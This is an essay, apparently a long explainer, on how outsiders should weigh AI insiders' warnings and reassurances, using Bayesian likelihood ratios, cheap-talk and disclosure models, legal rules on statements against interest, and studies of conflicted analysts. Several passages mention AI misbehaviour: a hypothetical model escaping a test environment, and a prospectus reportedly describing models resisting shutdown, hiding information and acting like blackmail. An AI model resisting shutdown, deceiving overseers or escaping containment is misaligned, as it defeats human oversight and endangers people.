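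In an example with invented numbers, the risk from AI is either high (a one-in-five chance of catastrophe within ten years) or low (one in 200). An outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, so her overall estimate of catastrophe is about 2.5%. An insider has private evidence, judges correctly 80% of the time whether the risk is high or low, and says exactly what he thinks.

This insider has an 80% chance of warning her if the risk is high and a 20% chance if it is low, so his warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. If he warns her, her odds that the risk is high rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%, and her overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises to about 6.5%. If he reassures her instead, her odds that the risk is high fall to 1:36, or about 2.7%.

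The insider is right 80% of the time, but his warning leaves her only 31% confident that the risk is high. Out of 1,000 situations like hers, the risk is high in 100, and he warns in 80 of those. It is low in the other 900, and he mistakenly warns in 180 of those. So only 80 of his 260 warnings, or 31%, are right.

The table shows how the same outsider's odds change when the insider has different habits. Each ratio measures how strongly a reassurance favours low risk, so she divides her odds of high risk by it.

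| Insider | Warning's ratio | Chance of high risk after a warning | Reassurance's ratio | Chance of high risk after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4 | 31% | 4 | 2.7% |
| Reluctant to warn | 4 | 31% | 1.24 | 8.2% |
| Alarmist | 1.24 | 12% | 4 | 2.7% |
| Reluctant or alarmist, equally likely | 1.44 | 14% | 1.44 | 7.2% |
| Slow to see danger | 10 | 53% | 1.9 | 5.5% |

### An insider who hides what he thinks

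The reluctant insider judges the risk as well as the unbiased one, but he has a reporting bias, perhaps because he fears for his career. When he is privately worried, he says so only 30% of the time and otherwise reassures. He therefore warns with probability 24% if the risk is high (30% of 80%) and 6% if it is low (30% of 20%). His reluctance cuts both probabilities by the same proportion, so he is still four times as likely to warn if the risk is high as if it is low.

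His reassurances become weaker evidence instead, because he gives many of them while hiding his worry. He gives one with probability 76% if the risk is high and 94% if it is low, a ratio of about 1.24. Hearing one should lower the outsider's probability that the risk is high only from 10% to 8.2%.

His warning is such strong evidence only because he never warns when he is privately calm. Suppose he also warned 5% of the times he was calm, perhaps because he enjoyed the attention. He would then warn with probability 25% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. The ratio would drop to 2.5, and his warning would raise the outsider's estimate to about 22% rather than 31%. He is calm most of the time, so even if he rarely warns when calm, those warnings make up a large share of the total.

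The alarmist insider has the opposite bias. When he is privately calm, he says so only 30% of the time and otherwise warns. His warnings therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1.24 and raise a 10% estimate to about 12%, but his reassurances are as informative as an unbiased insider's.

In all these cases, the outsider's expected change of belief is zero before she hears anything. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* makes this point about car advertisements. If you expect an ad to make you like the car more on average, you are reacting wrongly, and you can treat a company's choice to show you an ad as a good sign only if you treat its choice not to as a bad one. The outsider estimates that the reluctant insider will warn just 7.8% of the time. Her large but rare rise to 31% after a warning exactly balances her small but frequent drop to 8.2% when there is none. Someone who becomes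 more worried after every warning, but no less worried when insiders sound calm, will grow more alarmed over time whatever the truth is.

### When the direction of the bias is unknown

Often an outsider suspects that an insider is biased but can't tell which way. Suppose the insider is equally likely to be reluctant to warn or alarmist, and that he gives a warning with probability 59% if the risk is high and 41% if it is low. A warning then favors high risk by a ratio of about 1.44, and a reassurance favors low risk by the same ratio. If the outsider starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, a warning raises it to about 14% and a reassurance lowers it to about 7%.

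These results are much weaker than an average of the two insiders' ratios would suggest. The alarmist warns about ten times as often as the reluctant insider, so a warning the outsider hears has a 91% chance of coming from an alarmist. Reassurances are more likely to come from the reluctant insider, who gives them regardless of what he thinks. Finding out which way a speaker leans can therefore be more useful to the outsider than hearing another statement from him.

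Listeners who disagree about a speaker's bias will respond differently to the same words. Suppose two outsiders both start at 10% and hear the same warning. If one is 90% sure that the speaker is reluctant to warn, she should raise her estimate to about 21%. If the other is 90% sure that he is an alarmist, she should raise hers to only about 12%. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that people who follow Bayes' rule can stay divided, or grow further apart, when they are unsure and disagree about how biased public information is, so more information of the same kind may not bring them together.

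A suspicious listener may even update in the opposite direction from what the source says. For example, negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens voters' support for that candidate. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that this can happen in a model of rational voters who distrust the source, although researchers sometimes interpret it as motivated reasoning.

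A warning about AI should lower an outsider's estimate of the risk only if she believes that insiders warn more often when the risk is low than when it is high. She might think, for example, that labs talk about extinction mainly when their progress has stalled and they need attention. If the probability of a warning were 40% when the risk is high and 60% when it is low, hearing one should lower her probability that the risk is high from 10% to about 7%. Believing that warnings are marketing doesn't justify a lower estimate if labs would issue them whatever the risk, because a warning is then equally likely in both cases and she should stay at 10%.

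### An insider who is slow to see danger

A knowledge bias works differently because it changes what the insider privately believes. Suppose an insider always says what he thinks but resists alarming conclusions. He becomes worried 50% of the time when the risk is high and only 5% of the time when it is low. His warning has a ratio of 10 and would raise the outsider's estimate to about 53%. His reassurance has a ratio of 1.9 and would lower her estimate to 5.5%.

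His warnings are stronger evidence than the unbiased insider's because he needs more evidence before he gives one. That doesn't make him the better judge, since he misses half the cases in which the risk is high. The reluctant insider's warnings never gain strength this way. Their ratio can't exceed 4, because the private judgment they rest on has a ratio of only 4.

The same person may have both biases. If the slow insider also voices only 30% of his worries, his warnings keep their ratio of 10, but the ratio of his reassurances falls to about 1.16. The outsider should therefore barely update when the insider says everything is fine.

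### When a biased adviser is the most useful one

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice. He found that she should sometimes seek advice that favours the choice she already leans towards, even if it is no easier to get and she doesn't enjoy hearing it.

In the example, suppose the outsider is an official who will restrict AI only if she thinks the chance of high risk is above 40%. A warning from the unbiased insider takes her only to 31%, so nothing he says can change her decision. A warning from the slow insider takes her to 53%, and she restricts AI. Wing Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, explains that overcoming a strong prior belief takes strong evidence, which an adviser who readily recommends the alternative doesn't supply.

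In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies Calvert's model to three historical foreign-policy decisions. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation can't.

One drawback of relying on such advisers is that the official will usually come away a little more confident in what she already thought, since the slow insider will reassure her about 90% of the time. Wing Suen finds that a preference for like-minded advisers can polarise opinion for this reason, and that the bias may never go away if information takes money or effort to get. The best choice of adviser also depends on the decision. An official who would restrict AI at 15% would do better with the unbiased insider, who raises more false alarms than the slow one but misses fewer real dangers. Her low threshold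 means she minds a missed danger far more than a needless restriction.

Unlike Calvert, Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, treat the exchange as a game in which the adviser and the official respond to each other's strategies. In their model an official is inclined to approve a project, and an adviser who knows its true cost can tell her to go ahead or stop. She ignores the objections of an adviser who is too hostile to the project, because he would object to nearly anything. Her best adviser leans as she does, because he says "stop" exactly when she would want to if she knew the cost. If she also has to persuade a sceptical parliament, she may do better with someone closer to its views, because members will find his approval more convincing.

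People find this kind of reasoning hard. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) report an experiment in which 201 Americans guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of blue and red balls. They could first consult one expert. Some "Blue Experts" knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the rest knew nothing and always said blue. "Red Experts" worked the same way, except that the uninformed ones always said red. When a Blue Expert said red, the ball had to be red, so the likelihood ratio was infinite, but participants followed that advice only 83% of the time.

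In one version, 80% of the balls were blue, and 70% of Red Experts knew the colour, compared with 30% of Blue Experts. Asking a Blue Expert was still better. Even after a Red Expert said red, the ball had a 55% chance of being blue, so his advice could never change a sensible guess. But participants chose the Blue Expert in only 24% of decisions. Across the experiment, they generally gave too much weight to messages that matched the expert's bias and too little to messages that went against it.

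The participants in this game about balls for a dollar prize knew exactly how each expert behaved. An outsider listening to a lab employee has a harder problem. Real insiders can also be honest but wrong, so nothing they say has an infinite likelihood ratio.

### Why biased speakers are vague

So far we have assumed that insiders have fixed habits, but people choose their words based on how they expect others to take them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows the facts and a listener who makes the decision, when the two want somewhat different decisions. The speaker faces no direct penalty for saying one thing rather than another, and the listener can't check what the speaker says.

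A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare places Crawford and Sobel's model between two easy cases. If a firm asks applicants how good they are, everyone will say they are good, so the answer conveys nothing. If two people want exactly the same thing, they can speak freely and believe each other. Crawford and Sobel found that in between, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener makes better decisions the closer the speaker's preferences are to the listener's.

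Suppose the danger from a new AI system is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. An official wants to set the strictness of her rules equal to the danger. An insider knows the danger but wants the rules to be 10 points stricter. If she took his numbers at face value, he would report a danger of 30 as 40. She would learn to subtract 10, so he would start adding 20, and soon she could learn nothing from his exact numbers.

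The official can still believe the insider if he chooses between two vague messages, such as "minor" for a danger from 0 to 30 and "serious" for one from 30 to 100. She sets her rules at the middle of the range he reports, which is 15 or 65. An insider who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants rules at 40, halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Below 30 he prefers the rules she sets after hearing "minor", and above 30 he prefers the rules she sets after hearing "serious", so he has no reason to mislead her.

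If he wanted rules only 5 points stricter than she did, they could use three ranges. If he wanted them 25 or more points stricter, nothing he said could help her.

The ranges are also lopsided. This insider's "minor" narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale, while his "serious" could mean almost anything above that. If an insider wanted rules 10 points laxer than the official does, "minor" would cover everything from 0 to 70, and she would learn much more from "serious".

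The model makes the strong assumptions that the insider knows the truth exactly, that the official knows how far apart their preferences are and in which direction, and that nobody loses a reputation for getting things wrong. Even then, communication isn't guaranteed, because the official might ignore everything the insider says, and the insider would then have no reason to say anything meaningful.

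An outsider shouldn't assume a speaker's habits will stay the same. If officials started giving great weight to warnings, people who gain from alarm would have more reason to issue them, and the likelihood ratio of a warning would fall.

Outsiders who distrust insiders may prefer to ask an independent expert who knows less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader with a similar choice between an adviser who shares her aims and one who is better informed but more biased. If she consults both and the informed adviser becomes more biased, she may do best to drop the adviser who shares her aims, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If his bias grows further, she should replace him. Adding a trusted adviser can therefore change what the biased expert is willing to say.

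### What silence reveals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two groups. In the first, which includes Crawford and Sobel's model, speakers can say anything. In the second, speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it, for example because listeners can check what they say. An insider's forecast for 2036 belongs in the first group, while a lab's test records are closer to the second.

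Milgrom's 1981 paper is a starting point for the theory of checkable information. He imagines a salesman who can reveal or conceal each fact he knows about a product but can't misreport any. Milgrom shows that the buyer will assume the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman will reveal everything that matters.

Suppose everyone knows that each lab has given its new model a safety score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest. A lab with a 5 publishes it. Readers can then infer that a silent lab has at most a 4, so a lab with a 4 publishes too, to avoid looking worse than it is. The same reasoning then leads a lab with a 3 to publish, and then a lab with a 2. Readers can therefore conclude that a silent lab scored 1.

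This argument, known as unravelling, depends on conditions that AI labs rarely meet. Milgrom assumed that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any concealment, and can even verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". He called that last assumption extreme. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching slides, explains that readers can't treat silence as the worst news if disclosure is costly or if the speaker may have nothing to disclose.

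A lab may withhold a test result because publishing it could help competitors or hackers, and outsiders often don't know which tests the lab has run. Employees have usually promised to keep such results confidential, so they may stay silent about good news as well as bad.

A lab's silence is much weaker evidence of high risk if the lab would keep most reassuring results secret. Suppose a lab gets a reassuring result with probability 80% if the risk is low and 20% if it is high, and never publishes an alarming one. If it publishes 90% of its reassuring results, it stays silent with probability 82% when the risk is high and 28% when it is low. Silence is then about 2.9 times as likely when the risk is high, so an outsider who thought high risk was 10% likely should raise that to about 25%. If secrecy leads the lab to publish only 10% of its reassuring results, the probabilities of silence are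 98% and 92%, and she should raise her estimate only to 10.6%.

Confidentiality protects a lab with something to hide, because outsiders cannot distinguish its silence from that of other labs. When Anthropic withheld evidence about its research speed, saying it could help other developers, outsiders could not conclude that the evidence was alarming, since the company would have had the same reason to withhold reassuring evidence about its speed. Outsiders can learn more from silence by asking for something easy and safe to reveal, such as whether the lab ran a particular test and whether the model passed, because a lab that refuses has fewer innocent explanations.

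She learns even less from an employee's silence. If confidentiality rules and caution mean that a worried insider speaks up only 5% of the time, his silence should lower her estimate from 10% to about 9.7%.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that any fact left out is no better than the worst one he heard. A reader of a short safety summary can reason the same way if she knows that the company chose what to include, and so can someone listening to a campaigner list his three most frightening examples.

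### What a stated "10%" is worth

When an insider gives a number instead of a warning, an outsider can fit it into what she already believes, rather than adopt it or average it with her own number. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi 2008), a survey of research on experts and non-experts, describes one approach of this kind, in which the expert announces a probability and the listener has to combine it with her existing beliefs.

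To do this, the outsider needs to know how the insider reached his estimate. Suppose he thought there was a 2% chance of catastrophe before he joined a lab, and what he saw there raised it to 10%. His odds rose from 1:49 to 1:9, so his evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. An outsider who starts at 1% and trusts his reading of the evidence should multiply her own odds by 5.4, giving a probability of about 5%.

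If she already put the risk at 10% for reasons of her own, the same evidence should take her to about 38%. She should move even though they gave the same number, because his 10% combines a low starting point with alarming evidence that she didn't have. Averaging their two figures would have left her at 10%.

Now suppose that the insider started at 50% and lowered his estimate to 10% while at the lab. His evidence then points toward lower risk, and an outsider who starts at 10% should drop to about 1.2%. The same 10% estimate can therefore be a reason for more worry or less, depending on where the insider started. Insiders tell outsiders much more when they explain what they used to think and what changed their minds than when they give only their latest figure.

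These calculations assume that the outsider doesn't already have the insider's evidence, that the insider interpreted it correctly, and that he reports his belief honestly. If she knew that he always doubled the odds, she could halve them and read his 10% as about 5%. If he might be doubling or halving them, his real belief could be anywhere from 5% to 18%, so his answer is far less precise than it looks. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests reading such a number as a broad category, perhaps "worrying but not likely", whenever the speaker has a stake in the response and nobody can check him.

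### Counting the same evidence twice

Insiders often give reasons for their conclusions. Suppose an insider says the risk is high because a model escaped from a test environment. The outsider looks into the incident and decides it is three times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. Since the insider's warnings normally have a likelihood ratio of 4, she might multiply the two numbers to get 12, which would raise her probability that the risk is high from 10% to 57%.

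That would be a mistake if his warning rested on the incident. Bayes' rule lets her multiply two ratios only if the second one takes account of what she has already learned:

combined ratio = ratio of the incident × ratio of the warning, given the incident

If anyone who knew about the incident would have warned her regardless of whether the risk was high or low, his warning adds no evidence beyond the incident. Its likelihood ratio given the incident is 1, so she should stop at 25%. If he also has some private evidence, his warning might still have a ratio of 1.5, which would take her to 33%.

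He may also understand the incident better than she does. Perhaps he knows that the model had planned its escape for days, which makes the incident more alarming than she thought. She should then raise her ratio of 3 for the incident, but she still shouldn't multiply by the full weight of his warning.

Her starting figure can contain the same mistake. If she reached 10% after years of reading that people at the labs were frightened, she has already counted some of what the next frightened insider will tell her. She would do better to start from what she would believe if she had never heard from any of them, and then count each piece of evidence once.

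## Should insiders' warnings count for more than their reassurances?

A common argument for taking Coxon and Hubinger seriously is that they are speaking against their own financial interest. AI companies profit when customers, investors and governments think AI is safe, so employees are unlikely to say it could kill everyone unless they mean it. They have also seen evidence that outsiders haven't. On this argument, their warnings should count for more than their colleagues' reassurances.

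This works for some insiders. For others it fails, and for a few the reassurance is the statement that deserves extra weight.

### The legal rule on damaging admissions

American courts rely on a similar argument. They normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The Supreme Court listed the dangers of hearsay in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). The speaker might have lied, misperceived or misremembered the events, or been misunderstood, and nobody can cross-examine him.

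Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for statements against interest, which are statements so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them. A report from the New Jersey Courts quotes the federal drafters' assumption that people do not make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

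The exception addresses only one of the dangers the Court identified, which is lying. A driver who admits that he ran a red light is probably sincere, but he may have misremembered the colour. Similarly, the argument can show that Hubinger believes what he wrote about extinction, which few careful readers doubted, but not that he is right.

The rule is also narrower than people tend to assume. It lets a jury hear the statement but doesn't require the jury to believe it. The interests it lists are financial and legal, so embarrassing one's employer would not be enough. In criminal cases, a confession offered under the rule also needs corroboration. A 2010 committee note, reproduced by Justia, extended this requirement to statements offered by the prosecution, and under the newest wording, judges must consider any evidence that supports or undermines the statement.

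Finally, the federal exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, because courts would rather question the speaker directly. Legislators who want to know what Hubinger has seen can also question him.

### Whether a warning costs the speaker anything

It is hard to say whether Hubinger's September warning served Anthropic's interests. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that his post could complicate the company's share offering, while people who called it fear marketing thought it would help. Hubinger's own interests may differ from the company's. A lower share price could cost him money if he owns shares, but a frank warning could raise his standing among the safety researchers whose opinion he presumably values most.

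Three weeks later Anthropic itself gave investors a similar warning, about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in its prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Keverenge's *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (2026) describes such warnings as now part of the company's pitch to investors.

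Warnings in a prospectus are seldom statements against interest, because shareholders can sue over a serious risk the company left out but have little reason to sue over one it exaggerated. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted that sentence whether the company's staff put the chance of extinction at 10% or at 0.1%, so it hardly helps an outsider decide between those estimates.

Even a warning that clearly harms the insider who gives it isn't always stronger evidence than a warning from an unbiased colleague. As the earlier examples showed, it depends on whether the insider is slow to become worried or just reluctant to say so.

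### How investors treat conflicted analysts

Some analysts at investment banks are in a similar position. They advise clients to buy, hold or sell a company's shares while their bank earns fees for underwriting the company, or arranging the sale of its new shares. These analysts may know the company unusually well and have a reason to flatter it. Unlike a forecast of extinction, their advice can soon be checked against how the shares performed.

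*Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) examined 2,400 sales of new shares by American companies already on the stock market. It paired the lead underwriter's analyst with an analyst from an unconnected bank who had rated the same company within 60 days. Before the sale, about 80% of the underwriters' analysts rated the company "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 61% of the others. Fewer than 1% rated it "sell" or "strong sell", compared with about 6% of the others.

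Investors seem to have understood this. In the first year after a sale, when an unconnected analyst rated a company "hold", its share price fell within three days by about 0.7% relative to companies of similar size. When the underwriter's analyst said "hold", the fall was 2.2 percentage points larger, apparently because investors took it to mean "sell". They reacted similarly to "buy" ratings from the two groups. Over the following months the underwriters' ratings were no less reliable than the others, so the investors' adjustment looks about right.

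Lukewarm statements from AI executives may deserve the same reading. If an executive who has always said the risks are under control starts calling them "challenging", the change could be a much stronger warning than the word alone.

Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, found that investors did much worse. They studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and compared 112 "buy" recommendations by the lead underwriters' analysts with 102 by other analysts. Prices rose by 2.7% around the underwriters' recommendations and 4.4% around the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A year later, the underwriters' picks had done 5.3% worse than companies of similar size, and the other picks had done 13.1% better. Investors had discounted the conflicted advice by less than two percentage points, but the gap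 after a year was 18 points.

Differences between the two studies might explain this. Lin and McNichols compared advice about the same established companies and stopped counting when an analyst changed a rating, while Michaely and Womack compared advice about newly public companies, often different ones. Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the underwriters' poor results, since 12 of 14 banks did better when recommending companies that a rival had brought to market.

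These analysts could have been sincere, since a company is likely to hire the bank that values it most highly. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals what they thought, and 23 blamed deliberate bias, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The researchers point out that the bankers' answers ran against their own interest, but the bankers were still only giving an opinion about other people's motives.

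Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, proposed a better way to separate sincere optimism from deliberate distortion. They compared the recommendation and the earnings forecast that an analyst issued at the same time. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be optimistic in both, whereas one who is distorting the recommendation has less reason to distort the forecast. Outsiders could make a similar comparison at AI labs, for example between what an executive tells the public about the pace of progress and the figures the company uses to plan its spending.

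An earlier paper by the same pair, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004), shows that listeners differ in how well they correct for bias. It used New York Stock Exchange records from 1993 to 2002, treating large trades as the work of institutions and small ones as the work of individuals. Large traders showed no unusual buying after a "buy" recommendation, and they sold after a "hold". Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing unusual after a "hold".

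Large traders also discounted underwriters' analysts more heavily than other analysts, while small traders made no distinction. The effort of finding out which analysts have a conflict can't fully explain this. Analysts whose firms never underwrote anything were easy to identify, yet small traders didn't favour them. Small traders could also have noticed that fewer than one recommendation in twenty was negative. A portfolio that took the advice at face value lost money, particularly when the advice came from underwriters' analysts.

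Someone hearing an AI insider for the first time is in some ways like a small trader, though the insider's conflict of interest has been front-page news. Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake of discounting everything insiders say. *Conflict or Credibility* defends conflicted analysts on the grounds that their research conveyed real good news that legal liability made too risky for companies to announce directly. A lab's reassurance can likewise be well informed and true even when it is self-interested.

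The statement that matters most here is an outright warning from someone who stands to lose by it. These studies provide little evidence of how reliable such warnings are, because analysts with a conflict of interest almost never said "sell". Michaely and Womack found three "sell" recommendations out of 360, none from an underwriter. Lin and McNichols had 11 from lead underwriters in their study of market reactions, too few to analyse with confidence.

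### Newspapers that endorse the other side

Newspaper endorsements offer more examples, because newspapers sometimes support the candidate they would be expected to oppose. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2009), a draft of a paper published in 2011, used surveys from the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. About 12% of the 32,014 respondents were interviewed after their newspaper had endorsed a candidate.

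Chiang and Knight estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democrat, given its owner and its readers' voting plans before the endorsement. For 2000, they put the probability at 90% for the *New York Times* and 17% for the *Dallas Morning News*. Both endorsed the expected candidate, and each persuaded less than 1% of its readers. The *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* made surprising endorsements and persuaded about 3%.

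The model behind these estimates explains why surprise should matter. Each paper receives some information about which candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if that information is favourable enough to pass a threshold, *p*. A right-leaning paper has a higher threshold. When a paper endorses the Democrat, a reader learns only that its information passed, and she should move towards the Democrat in proportion to

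φ(*p*) / (1 − Φ(*p*))

Here φ(*p*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *p*, and Φ(*p*) is the share of the curve below it. The formula gives the average strength of the information among the cases that pass. If a newspaper has a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat, its endorsement of the Democrat scores about 0.2, while an endorsement of the Republican would score about 1.8, nine times as much. A newspaper equally likely to endorse either candidate scores about 0.8 whichever it picks.

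Readers behaved roughly as the model predicts. Once Chiang and Knight accounted for how surprising an endorsement was, the endorsement itself had no clear effect. The result isn't very robust. It became only marginally significant when they let support for the candidates follow a different trend among each paper's readers, and lost significance in another check. The study also can't show that readers were right to respond this way, because nobody can measure which candidate would have been the better president.

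### Does weight follow surprise?

The endorsement model suggests that outsiders should give an AI insider's statement more weight the more surprising it is from that speaker. Part of this rule follows from the earlier point that an outsider can't expect listening to make her more or less worried on average. If an insider warns one time in ten and otherwise reassures, a warning should shift her level of worry nine times as far as a reassurance, however honest or wise he is.

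If an insider warns one time in ten and reassures the rest of the time, his warnings should move an outsider nine times as far as his reassurances, but this ratio doesn't determine how far either should move her. If he decides what to say by rolling a ten-sided die, his warnings are just as rare and shouldn't move her at all. She therefore can't conclude from surprise by itself that one person's warning deserves more weight than another's. She also needs to know how well each of them judges danger, and whether the rare statement is rare because the speaker holds it to a high standard.

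A statement deserves extra weight for being surprising only if the listener had an accurate idea of what the speaker normally says. Hubinger's post will surprise someone who imagines that everybody at an AI company is a salesman, but not someone who knows that he leads alignment research and that such people have been saying similar things for years.

With those limits, the rule is sound. It is more useful than the argument from interest because it covers conflicts over money, status and loyalty without requiring anyone to add them up. It also applies to people whose beliefs lean one way even though they have nothing to gain.

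### Five speakers

The table applies the rule to five invented cases. As in the earlier examples, the outsider starts out 10% confident that the risk from AI is high. The figures for how often each speaker would make the statement are guesses, chosen to show how much the speaker's usual leaning matters.

| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if risk is high | Chance if risk is low | Her 10% becomes |
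|---|---|---|---|
| Product executive reassures | 92% | 98% | 9.4% |
| Head of a safety-branded lab warns | 90% | 75% | 12% |
| Safety researcher hired for being worried warns | 95% | 70% | 13% |
| The same safety researcher reports relief | 5% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Capabilities researcher warns | 40% | 8% | 36% |

A product executive's reassurance is almost no evidence that AI is safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia could be expected to compare AI to a microwave oven if it were safe, and in most cases if it were dangerous. If he said he was frightened, outsiders should pay close attention.

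The head of a lab that advertises its caution is in a different position. Dario Amodei has warned about AI for years, and his company's reputation depends partly on taking the danger seriously, so another warning from him should move an outsider only slightly. It would be more informative if he said the danger had largely passed, but less so than if one of his safety researchers said it, because he also has products to sell to customers who would like to hear it.

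A safety researcher's warning is weak evidence about the overall risk, even when it is completely sincere. Marks went to Anthropic because he was already worried, so he would probably be worried now even if everything he had seen there were mildly encouraging.

A researcher's reassurance should count for more than his warning when he has strong reasons to stay worried. Someone has such reasons if he took the job because he feared extinction, his friends fear it too, and his work matters less if the problem turns out to be easy. If he stops being afraid after looking at the evidence, outsiders should become noticeably less worried. Hubinger's post included a small example that most readers overlooked. He said the risk from current models is low, which deserves more weight coming from him than from Anthropic's press office.

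However, relief could also come from the distortion that Leo Gao described in the labs' safety teams. If it often does, the researcher might report relief 15% of the time when the risk is high and 35% of the time when it is low, and the outsider's estimate would fall to 4.5% instead of 1.8%. She should ask what changed his mind, because a new method that survived serious attempts to break it would justify his relief in a way that several enjoyable years at the company would not.

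A capabilities researcher's warning fits the usual argument best, because he presumably would prefer to think that making models more powerful is reasonable. Coxon seems to be such a researcher, which is a good reason to take his warning more seriously than one from a safety team. But the 36% in the table depends on the assumption that people in his job are normally slow to worry. Some engineers join labs because they already believe AI will be overwhelmingly powerful, and a few of them already fear it. An outsider who learned that Coxon feared extinction before he trained any models should move him up to the third row.

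### "Too dangerous for anyone but us"

Some statements combine a warning with a reassurance. The best-known example is the claim that AI is extremely dangerous, so careful people must build it before careless people do. Because the warning sounds like an admission, listeners may find the whole statement more credible.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Williamson*. Police caught a man named Harris with cocaine in his car. He confessed to transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson, and prosecutors wanted to use the whole confession against Williamson. The Court chose the "narrower reading" of the rule (opinion reproduced by FindLaw), which covers only remarks that damage the speaker. It reasoned that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie, especially when the truth is self-incriminating. An arrested man who admits a small part in a crime may be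 trying to shift the blame to someone else.

The lab's argument has a similar structure but is weaker in one respect, because Harris's admission hurt him, while the lab's warning isn't against its interest. A company that presents itself as the careful one needs AI to be dangerous, since otherwise customers and governments would have little reason to prefer a careful builder. The warning also supports the conclusion that the company should carry on.

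An outsider can do as the Court did and separate the statement into its claims, which include at least that AI is very dangerous, that others will build it regardless, and that this company is safer than its rivals. The danger may be real, but the company would assert it even if it weren't. The claim about rivals flatters the speaker. Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the company's good influence outweighs the extra speed it adds to the race, and access to unreleased models gives an insider no special insight into whether it does.

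The same distinction applies to Hubinger's post. His admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves more weight than his assurance that the company is trying its best, because the admission hurts Anthropic's claim to be the careful builder.

The same reasoning sometimes favours a lab. Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, but he also said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He had just resigned in protest, so he had little reason to say that unless he believed it.

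### One model's behaviour and everyone's survival

Lin and McNichols found that conflicted analysts were more optimistic than unconnected analysts on some measures but not others. Their forecasts of the current year's earnings averaged 7.04% of the share price, against 7.09% for the unconnected analysts, which is not a meaningful difference. Their forecasts of five-year growth were slightly more optimistic, at 21.3% against 20.7%, and their recommendations were much more so. Anyone can check an earnings forecast within a year, but a recommendation often has no date attached and no agreed test. Lin and McNichols suggest that analysts may exaggerate where investors are least able to catch them, although companies may also choose banks that believe in their long-term prospects.

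AI insiders make both kinds of claim. "The new model hid its reasoning in a test last week" resembles an earnings forecast, because records exist and colleagues could contradict it. "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" resembles a recommendation, though the wait for an outcome is much longer.

Keverenge reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes models resisting shutdown, hiding information and doing things that resemble blackmail. These are statements about events, and a company that invented them would risk lawsuits for no obvious gain, so an outsider can accept that they happened. The prospectus also has a sentence about existential risk, but that is a judgment about the future and would be hard to prove wrong in court.

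An insider's sincerity also adds much less to a forecast than to a report of something he observed. Suppose he is 50 times as likely to honestly report that a model hid its reasoning if it did as if it didn't. An outsider who thought this was 10% likely should think it about 85% likely after hearing his report. But suppose he is only 1.5 times as likely to honestly judge the overall risk to be high when it is high as when it isn't, because nobody has had much chance to learn what comes before a catastrophe. Then his judgment should raise her estimate from 10% to only about 14%, even if she is certain he is sincere. The against-interest argument can remove her doubts about his honesty, but it can't improve his judgment, so it helps least with forecasts of overall risk, where people most want to use it.

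This is one reason to base policy on past incidents where possible. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall describes security experts who responded to Coxon and Hubinger by pointing to events already on record, which they argued call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Someone can accept their argument without deciding how far to trust anyone's estimate for 2036. But their argument doesn't address Hubinger's fear, which is about systems that don't exist yet.

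### Deferring at a discount

People who follow the debate closely often notice that those who know most about AI risk tend to give high estimates, and they find many of the arguments persuasive. They then lower the estimates because the community consists largely of people who were worried to begin with. One person who described this approach in an online discussion arrived at an estimate near 5%.

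Safety researchers' estimates of AI risk can be too high even if they are all honest and reason well, because the people who worry most are more likely to take the job. Imagine that 100 equally capable people study the risk. Sixty conclude that it is 1%, thirty that it is 5%, and ten that it is 20%, for an average of 4.1%. If the ten most worried take jobs in AI safety, along with ten of those at 5%, the average among safety researchers will be 12.5%. An outsider who hears only from them will get a figure about three times the average for the whole group.

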